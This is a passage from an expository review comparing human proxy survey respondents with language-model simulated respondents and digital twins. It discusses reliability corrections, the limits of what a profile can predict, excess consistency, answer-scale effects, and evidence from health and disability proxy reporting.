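Reliability here is the correlation between repeated answers. The twins gave nearly the same answers when the researchers ran them again, with a reliability of about 0.98, while the people's reliability was 0.76. Correcting for both raises the correlation from 0.64 to 0.64 / √(0.76 × 0.98), or about 0.74. Almost all of the increase comes from the people's inconsistency.

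The higher figure estimates how well the twins track people's stable views. For predicting what someone will tick on a particular day, 0.64 is the relevant figure. The correction assumes that the noise in the first answer is unrelated to the noise in the second. If people remember and repeat their earlier answers, 0.76 is too high and the correction is too small. If their opinions changed during the two weeks, the formula treats that change as noise and overstates the twins' accuracy.

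The 0.74 is not directly comparable with the correlations for the Illinois couples, which have not been corrected for unreliability. If the self-reports and partner reports there each had a reliability of 0.8, for instance, the correction would raise a correlation of 0.49 to 0.61.

### Why other tests found so little

Other researchers have found much weaker results. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, mostly about personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies and gave the twins the same tasks. The 164 outcomes included willingness to share a news article and attitudes to hiring algorithms.

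The twins' answers correlated with people's own at an average of 0.197, compared with 0.145 for answers based on demographics alone. More information about the person helped, as expected from the research on human proxies, but not by much. None of the alternatives the researchers tried, including newer models, did better than 0.232.

Peng and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier version of Park's study to how each team calculated its correlations. For each person, Park's team compared the twin's answers with the person's own across questions. Suppose everyone rates honesty 6 out of 7 and cheating 2 out of 7. A twin that gives those ratings will have a perfect correlation across the questions even if it captures nothing specific to that person. Peng and colleagues instead took one outcome at a time and compared answers across people, which tests whether the twins capture differences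 between people.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the 0.64 in Park's updated study is also a correlation across people. Unreliable answers can't account for the difference either. Even if people's answers in Peng's studies had a reliability of only 0.5, correcting for that would raise 0.197 to just 0.28.

A more likely reason is that the twins in Peng's studies had less relevant information. People's opinions on politics, religion and family are often correlated, so some of their answers to the General Social Survey help predict the rest. A personality test is much less useful for predicting what someone will think of a hiring algorithm. Park's results vary in the same way. The correlation of 0.11 in the money games is lower than Peng's average, even though Park used the same people and model for the games as for the survey questions.

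Models also have something like projection. A model tends to give a default answer when it knows nothing about the target, and Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers were closer to this default than to the real person's answers. Park and colleagues found the same for simulations based on demographics, which matched the default 75% of the time and the person 61%. With interviews and surveys, they matched the default 64% of the time and the person 73%. Relevant information can therefore overcome the default, whereas the older couples kept predicting their own tastes despite decades of information about their partners.

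Unlike the partners in the holiday experiment, Peng's twins did not reliably come close to the human average. Their average answer differed from it by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the error expected from surveying only ten people.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) reports the weakest results. Wang used European Social Survey data from 30 countries, gave two small models profiles of up to 20 facts, such as age, education and political leaning, and asked them 42 of the survey's questions. Within countries, the typical correlation between simulated and real answers was never above 0.028. A regression on five demographic facts reached 0.210, but it had learned from real answers to the questions, and it still explained only about 4% of the variance.

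The models failed partly because of how Wang presented the answer options. For most questions the models saw only a range of numbers, such as 1 to 5, and they apparently read some of the scales backwards. On 22 questions, labeling the ends of the scale in words raised the within-country correlation from 0.010 to 0.079. Larger models might do better still, but Park and colleagues used a far stronger model and also got little from demographics. Wang didn't test twins based on interviews, so these results don't contradict Park's.

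The models did better at comparing countries. Adding the country's name to a profile of age and gender raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52, and further personal details brought no consistent improvement. Hoch found the reverse in people, who could predict their own spouse fairly well but not the average American. But using the average of a country's neighbours as the estimate ranked the countries about as well as the models did, and came closer to the real figures on 41 of the 42 questions.

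## Experiments on how a proxy constructs an answer

Paired studies show how often a proxy's answer matches the target's, but not how the proxy arrived at it. Schwarz and Wellens proposed that people answer for themselves by recalling particular occasions and circumstances, but answer for others by reasoning from what they think the other person is like. They tested this explanation in experiments in Germany.

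The psychologists Jones and Nisbett argued in 1971 that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's by stable traits. For example, a man who arrives late for work blames the traffic, while his colleague concludes that he is disorganised. One reason may be that the man remembers the days he arrived on time, which his colleague has forgotten or never noticed.

A survey proxy who wasn't there has no memory of the event and has to infer an answer. People answering for themselves also infer their answers when the event is distant or too routine to remember. Self-reports and proxy reports should therefore differ most on recent, specific events.

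The most direct evidence comes from an unpublished study by Bickart, Menon and Schwarz, in which people thought aloud while reporting their own or someone else's attitudes to groups such as labour unions and the Ku Klux Klan. Schwarz and Wellens report that 37.5% of the proxy answers drew on traits of the person, compared with 14% of self-reports. Features of the political group came up in 11.1% of proxy answers and 42.1% of self-reports.

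### Answers that agree too well

Someone who derives several answers from one general impression will produce answers that fit together. To test this, Schwarz and Wellens asked 65 people in a Mannheim shopping district how much they liked three German parties, and asked 67 others how much their spouse liked them. The Christian Democrats are conservative, and the Social Democrats and Greens are on the left. These are the correlations between liking one party and liking another:

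| Parties | Self-reports | Proxy reports |
|---|---|---|
| Christian Democrats and Social Democrats | −0.07 | −0.57 |
| Christian Democrats and Greens | −0.05 | −0.41 |
| Social Democrats and Greens | 0.37 | 0.46 |

People's own liking for the Christian Democrats barely predicted how much they liked the rival parties. The proxies seem to have placed their spouse somewhere on the left-right spectrum and worked out all three answers from that. The difference between self-reports and proxy reports was statistically significant for the first two pairs of parties but not for the third.

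However, 103 of the 132 people were women, so the experiment mostly compared women's opinions with women's beliefs about their husbands. If men's opinions are more consistent than women's, the proxies may have been right.

An experiment with 20 couples avoided this problem because both partners answered for themselves and for each other. It used eight pairs of questions, each pairing a general question with a specific one, such as whether war can be justified and whether the Gulf War was. For six of the eight pairs, the two answers were more strongly correlated in proxy reports than in self-reports. For example, interest in politics and following election campaigns correlated at 0.71 in proxy reports and 0.40 in self-reports.

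Only two of those six differences were significant by a lenient standard, and so was one difference in the opposite direction. The eight results were significant when combined, but that calculation assumes they are independent, and they all came from the same 20 couples. The evidence for the theory is therefore suggestive at best.

Schwarz and Wellens warn that a proxy with a single mistaken impression could answer related questions consistently and get them all wrong. They therefore caution against using consistency to judge proxy reports, though researchers often take it as a sign of good data.

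### Answers that change too little

A general impression of someone also leaves out how much their behaviour varies from week to week. Schwarz and Wellens asked 24 students how often they or their partner did things such as snacking or arriving late, in a typical week and in the highest and lowest weeks of the past month. On average, the students' estimates for the highest week were 4.4 occurrences above the typical week for themselves and 2.9 above for their partner. Their estimates for the lowest week were 4.5 occurrences below the typical week for themselves and 2.8 below for their partner.

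The 20 couples also reported hours of television watched on a typical day and on the day before. The two figures correlated at 0.52 in self-reports and 0.83 in proxy reports, as if the proxies had assumed that the day before was fairly typical.

If so, proxies should do best on questions about what someone usually does. Schwarz and Wellens tested this in a survey of 271 couples, who filled in questionnaires separately while an interviewer waited. The recent period was the past month for books and missed days and the past week for restaurant meals. The longer period was the past year for books and missed days and the past month for restaurant meals. These are the correlations between self-reports and proxy reports:

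| Behaviour | Recent period | Longer period | Usual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books read for pleasure | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Days of work or school missed through illness or injury | 0.17 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Restaurant meals | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

For books and missed days, partners agreed much more about the longer period than about the recent one, as the theory predicted. But they agreed less about usual behaviour than about the longer period, which contradicts the theory. The results for restaurant meals did not fit the theory either, perhaps because the couples ate out together and both remembered it. Each correlation comes from only 36 to 58 couples, and one or two people with long illnesses could account for much of the 0.95 correlation for missed days. In the Illinois study, correlations for missed days ranged from −0.05 to 0.82.

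If self-reports and proxy reports differ because people draw on different information, then prompting both partners to think about the same kind should bring their answers closer. This prediction also failed. Schwarz and Wellens first asked some couples about traits, such as whether the person was the type to be late, and others about circumstances that might make the person late. When both partners had thought about circumstances, their reports of lateness correlated at −0.06, compared with 0.93 among couples who got no prompt. Prompts didn't improve agreement about newspaper reading or drinking either. Schwarz and Wellens suggest that the same prompt made each partner think of different things, and recommend letting people answer in their own way.

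### Answers borrowed from the scale

A proxy with the right impression of someone still has to turn it into a number. A woman may know that her brother watches a lot of television without knowing whether that means 8 hours a week or 20. The answer options can suggest a figure, because people tend to assume that the middle of the scale is typical.

Schwarz and Bienias tested this in 1990, in experiments that Schwarz and Wellens describe. Students reported weekly television hours for themselves, a close friend or a "typical undergraduate", using a scale of either low or high frequencies. Schwarz and Wellens later repeated the test with their 271 couples. Their low scale ran from "up to 2½ hours" to "more than 10 hours", and their high scale started at "up to 10 hours" and ended at "more than 25 hours". Both scales therefore show how many people reported more than 10 hours:

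| Who answered, and about whom | High scale | Low scale | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, about themselves | 44% | 12% | 32 |
| Students, about a close friend | 51% | 14% | 37 |
| Students, about a typical undergraduate | 71% | 13% | 58 |
| Couples, about themselves | 54.5% | 30.5% | 24 |
| Couples, about their partner | 60.1% | 34.2% | 26 |

The scale affected everyone's answers, but it had by far the largest effect on answers about the typical undergraduate, whom the students could know only as a stereotype. Each figure for the students is based on only about 25 people. The couples' figures are based on more than 250 each, and the effect in that study was about the same for reports about partners as for self-reports. On a question about taking out the rubbish, the gap was 13 points for partners and 6 for self-reports, but that difference was not significant either.

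So the answer scale is no more of a problem for a spouse than for the target, but it may well be a problem for a proxy who knows little about the target. A language model with a short profile is more like the students who described a typical undergraduate than like a spouse.

### Simulated respondents matched to real Europeans

If language models also base their answers on a general impression, those answers should depend too much on the profile and be too consistent across questions. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) tested both predictions on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini.

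They took 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and built a simulated respondent from each one. Each profile contained 31 facts: the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances, such as age, education and health, and 21 answers about personal values, such as following rules or caring for nature. The models then answered 15 other survey questions on subjects including trust, immigration, religion and climate change. They received each question separately, so they could not look back at earlier answers to make later ones consistent.

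Suchecki and Florès then used the same regression to predict the answers of the real people and of each model from the 31 facts. In the first three rows of the table, 1 is the variance of real people's answers:

| Average over 15 questions | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance left unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
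| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Share of own variance explained | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Effective number of dimensions | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

The profile accounted for 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. People with the same profile differ a lot, and the simulated answers lacked most of that variation.

The models' answers varied less than real people's on some questions and more on others. When asked whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn, both models varied more because of the profile alone than real people varied in total. Interest in politics was at the other extreme. GPT-5-mini chose "quite interested" for 89% of the profiles and Gemini for 80%, while only 33% of real respondents chose it.

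The last row of the table measures how far the 15 answers move together. For *n* questions, the effective number of dimensions is

*n*² / (*n* + 2 × the sum of the squared correlations between all pairs of questions)

The formula gives *n* dimensions if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they are perfectly correlated. For the three German parties, it gives 2.7 dimensions for self-reports and 2.0 for proxy reports. For the 15 European questions, it gives nearly ten for people and about five for the models. Both the human proxies and the models therefore gave answers that were too consistent.

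Random error makes people's answers less predictable and less consistent than their real opinions. But Suchecki and Florès calculate that, on a typical question, error alone would explain the gap in predictability only if it made up more than three quarters of the variation in answers.

The models also gave more weight to facts whose meaning resembled the question. When the question was whether the government should reduce income differences, the person's rating of equal treatment accounted for 67% of the variation the profile could predict in GPT-5-mini's answers, 48% in Gemini's and 14% in people's own. Country was the best predictor of people's own answers. Across all 15 questions, personal values accounted for 70% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, 53% in Gemini's and 37% in people's.

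This resembles the think-aloud result, in which proxies reasoned from the other person's traits. Suchecki and Florès may have exaggerated the effect by always putting the values last in the prompt, just before the question. They also told the models to play a "consumer", although most of the questions were about social and political attitudes. Florès founded a company that offers synthetic samples.

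### Asking again and hiding facts

Asking the model several times, so that each run stands for a different person with the same profile, recovered little of the missing variation when Suchecki and Florès tested it. They put all 15 questions to 1,000 of the simulated respondents three times, using GPT-5-mini. Any two runs for the same respondent gave the same answer to a question 70.5% of the time. The variance between runs was 0.098 in human units, or 12% of the 0.808 that the profile leaves unexplained in people. The differences between runs are also random and average out, unlike the disagreement about immigration that two women with the same profile may have for years.

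Suchecki and Florès also tested how GPT-5-mini answers each question without the three facts that best predicted its answers. They either deleted these facts or replaced their values with "not recorded". For life satisfaction, for instance, they hid how the person felt about their income, their health and their main activity.

Deleting the facts lowered the variance explained by the profile from 0.427 to 0.230, and marking them as not recorded lowered it to 0.219. The two versions gave similar results, so the cause was the missing information, not the shorter prompt. About 53% of the answers changed when the facts were deleted, compared with about 30% between identical runs.

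The remaining 28 facts explained 0.184 of the variance in answers with the full profile and 0.230 after the other facts were hidden. This increase made up for about a fifth of the 0.243 that the hidden facts had contributed. In an earlier test that removed one fact at a time, the second most important fact became the most important on 13 of the 15 questions.

Deleting the three facts from the profile raised the share of answers that fell on the most common option from 45% to 55%, although a simulated respondent with less information might be expected to give more varied answers. Suchecki and Florès conclude that nothing in the model's output signals that information is missing. But the prompt required one of the listed answers and did not offer "don't know", so the experiment could not show whether the model would have used that option. The effect also varied by question. On life satisfaction,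 the profile explained only 10% as much variance after the deletion as before, while on the two immigration questions it explained more.

### The most that a profile can predict

A proxy who knows only the profile can't predict how a person differs from others with the same profile. This puts a ceiling on how well any such proxy can do. Split a person's answer into two parts:

person's answer = typical answer for the profile + individual difference

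The typical answer is the average among real people with that profile. The proxy's answer can be related to the typical answer but not to the individual difference, so

correlation between proxy and person = correlation between proxy and typical answer × √(share of variance explained by the profile)

The first term on the right can't be more than 1. If the profile explains 0.192 of the variance, then without more information, even a perfect model's correlation with the person can't exceed √0.192, or about 0.44.

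Suchecki and Florès found that the models' answers correlated with people's actual answers at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, about 60% of the 0.44 ceiling. The models' answers correlated with the typical answer at 0.59 and 0.55. Multiplying these figures by 0.44 gives 0.26 and 0.24, close to the observed correlations. The small excess may mean that the models captured patterns that the regression missed, so the true ceiling is probably a little higher. A more flexible statistical method explained 20.8% of the variance in people's answers, which raises the ceiling to 0.46.

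The ceiling also depends on the question. It is 0.30 for views on reducing income differences, which the profile hardly predicts, and 0.52 for religiosity. It does not apply to twins that have more information. The twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews and survey answers reached 0.64, though on different questions.

By the same reasoning, the answers of two real people with identical profiles should correlate at just 0.192, because the two share a typical answer but not their individual differences. The models therefore predicted the individuals better than a randomly chosen person with the same profile would have.

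A low correlation with individuals therefore isn't necessarily a fault. A perfect simulation of a population would have the full variety of human answers, but its simulated respondents would correlate with the matched individuals at only 0.19. The best way to predict each person is to give the typical answer for that person's profile, which raises the correlation to 0.44 but produces less than a fifth of the real variance. No method that uses only the profile can reproduce the full variance and also predict individuals that well.

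Gemini and GPT-5-mini fell between the two. After Suchecki and Florès corrected each model's average on each question, the models' answers were closer to the typical answer than a real person's about 60% of the time. Without that correction, the figure was 36% for both models, because their averages were off by 0.44 and 0.50 standard deviations.

### Whether newer models do better

Suchecki and Florès tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini in October 2026, when they were no longer among the strongest models. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) used the more recent Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and GPT-6.1-Sol. They gave the models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of respondents to American surveys.

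In all three models, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among real people, depending on the model and survey. When Bang and colleagues compared two samples of real people in the same way, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.08. They relate the difference between models and people to a finding from political science that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and only those who follow politics closely have consistent ideologies. Similarly, the Mannheim shoppers' views of one party were only weakly related to their views of its rivals.

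GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest ratio, 4.6, on a survey where Qwen's was 1.7. But GPT-6.1-Sol ran at a low reasoning setting and answered all of a respondent's questions in a single reply, which may encourage consistency, while Qwen answered them separately. So the comparison doesn't show that stronger models are worse, though it also isn't evidence that the problem is going away.

A system can be more consistent than people in one way and less consistent in another. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that one system, Scout, repeated its answers to identical questions more reliably than people do, but also agreed more often with opposing statements. On a different task, belief dropped at least once as agreement rose in 48% of people's sequences of answers, but in none of the models' sequences.

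To address the problem they diagnosed, Bang and colleagues gave each simulated respondent a level of interest in politics, a set of value priorities, and some issues on which the person was more liberal or conservative than others with similar politics. Respondents with less interest in politics had more of these departures. After adjustment to match published survey results for each party, the correlations between Qwen's answers on unrelated issues fell to 1.1 times the human level, and its answers were nearly as stable as people's.

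These added details are random, not facts about any real respondent. They can make the simulated population more realistic but can't raise the maximum accuracy of predictions about individuals.

### Change over time

Human proxies make people look too stable, but some simulated respondents make them look too changeable. Researchers often try to make simulated answers more varied by increasing the model's randomness, telling it to avoid stereotypes or adding a life story. Bang and colleagues found that, on Qwen, these methods reduced the excess correlation mostly by making the answers more random. The correlation between repeated answers was 33% to 59% of the figure for real people who answered again after ten days. A simulated panel would therefore show about twice as much change of opinion as the real one.

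None of that change reflects a change of opinion, because the model was answering the same question again. That much change is also not inevitable. In Suchecki and Florès's test, repeated answers from GPT-5-mini, without any of these methods, had a reliability of 0.825, compared with 0.76 for Park and colleagues' participants, who answered different questions two weeks apart. Whether simulated opinions look too changeable or too stable therefore depends on the model and its settings.

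Predicting real change is a harder test. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, using a panel survey that had followed the same Americans since 1986. They gave models a person's answers from rounds up to 2011 and asked the models to predict that person's 2019 answers.

Across 35 models, those with better general abilities also did better on most of the study's opinion and behaviour tasks, but accuracy on this task improved more slowly. All 35 were base models, which lack the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Ziems and colleagues chose them because that training tends to reduce the variety of answers. The largest had 70 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

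### Sensitivity to answer options

The way a question presents its options affects models as well as people, but not always in the same way. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Llama 2, on 2,578 pairs of questions, each made up of an original and an altered version. Some of the alterations are known to affect people's answers, such as reversing the order of the options, removing the middle one or adding "don't know". The others, such as typing errors, are known not to.

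No model reacted as people do to all of the changes, and every model reacted to some of the typing errors. People are less affected by wording when they are sure of their opinion, but the models did not show this pattern. Models trained on human feedback were generally less sensitive than base models to the changes that affect people and more sensitive to the typing errors. How well a model reproduced the spread of human opinions was also a poor predictor of whether it would react to wording as people do.

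Those models are now old, but recent tests still find that models use response scales differently from people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that models chose the ends of a scale 22 percentage points less often than people and the midpoint 17 points more often. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, people used all eleven points of a scale on immigration, while an OpenAI model used only 6 to 10.

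The order and labelling of the options also affect models' answers. In a small test in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026), which used 256 people's profiles, reversing the option labels shifted the predictions even of models trained on survey data. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier work in which correcting for order and labelling moved models' answers closer to an even spread across the options, so some of the apparent opinion in those answers was an effect of the layout. Suchecki and Florès always listed the options in the same order, so their results may include some of this effect.

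One way to reduce dependence on the rating scale is not to show it to the model. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Aslak and colleagues (2025) let models answer in their own words, then converted the text into ratings by comparing it with reference statements. They tested this on 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. According to Suchecki and Florès's summary, the method ranked the products at about 90% of the reliability of people's own repeated answers and produced a realistic spread of ratings. This result is favourable for ranking products, but it doesn't show that the method predicts individual buyers.

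Nobody seems to have repeated the television experiment on models, with one scale of low frequencies and one of high frequencies, though it would be easy to do. The results for students and couples suggest that the scale should shift the answers most when the model has only a description such as "a typical undergraduate", and least when it has detailed information about how the person spends their evenings.

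## Health and disability surveys that show which questions proxies get wrong

Proxies and models both rely on a general impression when they lack information about the target. Health surveys show where that causes the largest errors, because they include many different questions about each person, from how well they see to whether they feel depressed. Some questions are observable, meaning that another person could see or hear the answer, while others concern feelings, thoughts or private acts. The evidence only partly supports researchers' usual expectation that proxies do well on observable questions and badly on the rest.

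### Proxies for older and disabled Americans

Li, Harris and Lu (2015), in *Differences in proxy-reported and patient-reported outcomes*, used 2006 to 2011 data from a national survey of people on Medicare (the US public health insurance for older and disabled people) who lived at home. The data contained 76,115 self-reports and 8,822 proxy reports, counting each person once per year. People who were unable or unavailable to answer named their own proxy, often a spouse or child.

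Nobody in this survey had both a self-report and a proxy report, so the researchers compared similar people instead. They estimated each person's probability of having a proxy from age, gender, race, education, marital status, household size, income, type of Medicare coverage, other illnesses and dementia. They then paired each person who had a proxy with a self-reporter who had nearly the same probability, which produced 7,780 pairs. These are some of the results:

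| Problem | Self-reports | Proxy reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing money | 14.1% | 54.1% | 3.83 |
| Using the telephone | 8.7% | 32.0% | 3.70 |
| Eating | 3.5% | 10.8% | 3.10 |
| Making decisions | 13.8% | 39.3% | 2.85 |
| Using the toilet | 6.5% | 17.7% | 2.73 |
| Memory loss | 18.1% | 35.5% | 1.96 |
| Social activities | 44.8% | 53.8% | 1.20 |
| Losing interest in things | 20.8% | 23.3% | 1.12 |
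| Walking two or three blocks | 56.6% | 61.6% | 1.09 |
| Depression | 65.8% | 67.9% | 1.03 |
| Seeing | 34.4% | 34.9% | 1.01 |

Proxies reported more problems than self-reporters on all 26 questions except difficulty stooping or kneeling. Proxy-to-self-report ratios ranged from 1.01 to 1.09 for the senses, 1.03 to 1.12 for mood and 0.97 to 1.28 for mobility. They were higher for memory and thinking (1.80 to 2.85), basic daily activities (1.16 to 3.10) and household tasks such as shopping and managing money (1.28 to 3.83).

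Li, Harris and Lu conclude that proxy bias is largest when a question asks about something private, unobservable or complex. Using the toilet is private and managing money is complex, whereas other people can easily see whether someone walks a few blocks.

Several results don't fit that explanation. The ratios were among the highest for eating and using the telephone, which are easy to observe, and close to 1 for depression and loss of interest, which are inner states. The ratio for depression could not have been much higher than 1.5, because two thirds of self-reporters said they felt depressed, but the ratio for loss of interest could have been much higher than it was. Similar percentages don't show that the proxies knew which people were depressed, since errors about individuals can cancel out.

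Li, Harris and Lu acknowledge that the pairs may also have differed in ways they could not measure. Someone who can't use a telephone or follow a decision is more likely to need a proxy, and a record of dementia doesn't show how severe it is. Before matching, the ratio for managing money was 8.24, so the recorded differences accounted for a good part of the gap. Unrecorded differences may account for some of the rest, particularly on questions about thinking and everyday competence, where the ratios were highest.

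They also found that the relationship between proxy and target made little difference overall, but spouses' answers stood out on some questions. Spouses reported loss of interest 1.75 times as often as matched self-reporters did, while the ratio was 0.97 for other relatives and 0.81 for non-relatives. For social activities, the ratios were 1.50, 1.10 and 1.06. The relationship mattered less for managing money, where the ratios were 4.36, 3.64 and 4.14. Spouses may notice withdrawal that others miss, or they may feel its effects more and exaggerate it. The survey has no independent measure that could show which explanation is right.

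### The Washington Group questions

Many countries measure disability with six questions from the Washington Group, a body set up under the United Nations Statistical Commission. The questions cover seeing, hearing, walking, remembering, self-care and communication. A person counts as disabled if they have "a lot of difficulty" with any of these activities or cannot do it at all.

Beuoy and Goddard (2025) analysed answers from about 133,000 American adults in the National Health Interview Survey between 2010 and 2018 in *Does who responds matter?*. By the study's definition of disability, 54.3% of people with proxies were disabled, compared with 10.3% of self-reporters. After adjustment for characteristics such as age, education, employment and general health, the odds of counting as disabled were 4.48 times as high for people with proxies. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance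 of a no, so odds 4.48 times as high would raise a rate of 10.3% to about 34%, rather than multiplying it by 4.48.

This gap is weak evidence about the accuracy of proxies. The survey accepted a proxy only when a physical or mental condition prevented the person from answering, and the analysis had no measure of that condition. These people should have a high rate of disability, however accurately their proxies report it. It is more surprising that proxies reported no disability for 46% of them, though some may have had a short illness that did not affect any of the six activities.

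Beuoy and Goddard also suggest that people who answer for themselves may understate their difficulties because of stigma. If so, the proxies' higher figure could be closer to the truth. They recommend an experiment that assigns proxies at random, as the labour surveys in Tanzania and El Salvador did.

### Children and people with dementia

Research on children allows a more direct comparison, because a parent, a teacher and the child can all report on the same child. *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children* gives the main results of a review by De Los Reyes and colleagues, which combined 341 such studies published between 1989 and 2014. The average correlation between different people's reports was 0.30 for outward problems, such as fighting and breaking rules, and 0.25 for inward ones, such as anxiety and sadness.

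One person's report explains about 9% of the variance in another's for outward problems and 6% for inward ones, a very small difference in the expected direction. If lack of visibility were the main obstacle, adults and children should agree much better about fighting than they do. Two parents also agree more than a parent and a teacher do, perhaps because children behave differently at home and at school.

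A newer study, *Children's Cognitive Abilities Moderate Parent/Teacher Agreement on Internalizing and Externalizing Psychopathology*, found a larger difference. Parents' and teachers' reports correlated at 0.59 for outward problems and 0.39 for inward ones. These correlations come from a statistical model that removes some measurement error, so they are not directly comparable with the older averages.

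In the same study, teachers seem to have had trouble telling the two kinds of problem apart. Their reports of inward problems correlated about as strongly with parents' reports of outward problems (0.41) as with parents' reports of inward ones (0.39). The two kinds of problem correlated at 0.58 within teachers' own reports and at 0.67 within parents'. The adults may have formed a general impression of a troubled child and answered both sets of questions from it, much as the Mannheim shoppers seem to have done with their spouses' politics. But many children have both kinds of problem, which would also produce high correlations.

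Agreement between parents and children depends on what the child tells the parent as well as what the parent can see. *Attachment Problems and Mentalizing Capacity Relate to Parent–Child Informant Discrepancies* cites several studies in which parents and children disagreed more about both kinds of problem when their families had more conflict. But *Psychological Symptoms in Children with Radioulnar Synostosis*, a small study of children with fused forearm bones, found a very high correlation (0.84) between parents' and children's reports of anxiety. It notes that something in the family, such as the parent's own distress, might have influenced both reports.

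Many dementia studies use the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. *Convergent validity of EQ-5D with core outcomes in dementia* reports that patients and proxies agreed best about mobility, which proxies can observe, in two of the studies it reviews. One of those studies found the least agreement about usual activities. A third study, however, found a significant correlation between patient and proxy answers only for self-care.

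### Why proxies report too much in some studies and too little in others

Proxies in the Medicare survey reported more problems than self-reporters, but British proxies reported less work-related illness. A simple model shows how both can happen. Suppose a proxy knows the answer for a share *k* of targets and guesses for the others, saying yes for a share *g* of them. If the true share with the problem is *p*, and the proxy is equally likely to know about people with and without it, then

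reported share = *kp* + (1 − *k*)*g*

bias = (1 − *k*)(*g* − *p*)

Observability affects *k* and therefore the size of the error, while the proxy's assumption about what such people are like determines *g* and therefore the direction of the error. If 20% of people have a problem and proxies know the answer for half of all people, proxies who assume that half of the rest have the problem will report 35%. Proxies who assume that none of the rest have it will report 10%. If *g* equals *p*, there is no bias even when the proxy knows nothing, which may explain the Medicare result on depression.

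Li, Harris and Lu similarly suggest that proxies assume an old or disabled person has a limitation unless they have enough information to rule it out. They presumably make the opposite assumption about healthy adults of working age. Beuoy and Goddard cite earlier American research that fits this, in which proxies underreported sensory and mental health limitations among people aged 18 to 64 but overreported difficulty with daily activities among older people.

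Proxies and self-reports can also differ because the self-report is wrong. *Assessing the psychometric performance of EQ-5D-5L in dementia* reports that 76% of the care home residents it studied said they had no problems with washing or dressing. Staff reported no problems for 14% of residents, and relatives and friends for 10%. Some residents may have been unaware of their difficulties, or may have thought that help from staff meant there was no problem. The two proxy groups see residents in different circumstances but gave nearly the same figure, so they may well be closer to the truth here.

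Proxies' own circumstances can also affect their answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for Proxy Reporting in Aging Research* (Baidoo, Salihu and Salihu, 2024) describes research in which highly stressed caregivers rated patients' health lower than the patients did themselves. Caregivers who are proud of their work may play problems down, while those who feel burdened may exaggerate them.

The result also depends on what researchers compare the proxies' answers with. Baidoo and colleagues summarise a review in which researchers tested what older people could actually do. Compared with these tests, proxies overstated difficulties with walking and dressing but understated difficulties with phone calls, medication and bathing. The Medicare proxies reported far more trouble with telephones than self-reporters did. If both findings held for the same people, their self-reports would understate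 trouble with telephones even more than the proxy reports did.

Some proxies leave a question blank rather than guess, most often when it concerns something private or asks how frequent or severe a symptom is. Baidoo and colleagues recommend adding an "I don't know" option, because forcing a yes or no encourages inaccurate answers.

### Two instructions a proxy can follow

Pickard and Knight pointed out in 2005 that researchers ask proxies for two different things without always distinguishing them: the proxy's own view of the target's health, and a prediction of what the target would say about it. In *How are you doing in the eyes of your spouse?* (2021), Tol, Kuipers and colleagues used both versions of the EQ-5D with 120 orthopaedic patients and their proxies. In one version the proxy rates the patient's health, and in the other the proxy rates it as they think the patient would if they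 were able to.

A wife may think her husband's health is poor but know that he would call it good. She should then give a different answer to each version. Averages from two studies of people with dementia, which *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* reports, show how much the instruction can matter:

| Measure | Self-report | Proxy predicting the patient's answer | Proxy's own view |
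|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life in Alzheimer's disease | 34.7 | 32.1 | 29.5 |
| EQ-5D score | 0.609 | 0.555 | 0.492 |
| EQ-5D rating of overall health, 0 to 100 | 65.4 | 65.2 | 64.4 |

Asking for the patient's answer halved the gap on the first two measures. On the third there was hardly a gap to close.

The same review combined six studies. Average agreement was 0.36 when proxies predicted the patient's answer and 0.26 when they gave their own view, where 1 is perfect agreement. The margins of error overlap, and agreement was low either way. *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, which covers 63 people in aged care, reports agreement of 0.557 when proxies predicted the person's answer and 0.507 when they gave their own view. Differences between an individual's own report and the proxy's still ranged over more than half of the whole scale. Asking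 proxies to predict the person's answer therefore seems to improve averages more than knowledge of individuals.

Asking proxies to predict the target's answer makes sense when researchers want a self-report but cannot get one. The proxy's own view may be more useful when the target is a care home resident who does not realize they need help. Relatives who decide on a patient's treatment also have to choose between their own view and the patient's.

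*Informal carers' perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency often use "proxy" to mean only someone who answers as the patient would. In its 2009 guidance on patient-reported outcomes, the FDA discouraged proxy reports of this kind in drug trials. For patients who can't answer, it encouraged observers to report only events and behaviour they can observe. For example, a parent can report that a baby is crying, but not how much pain the baby feels.

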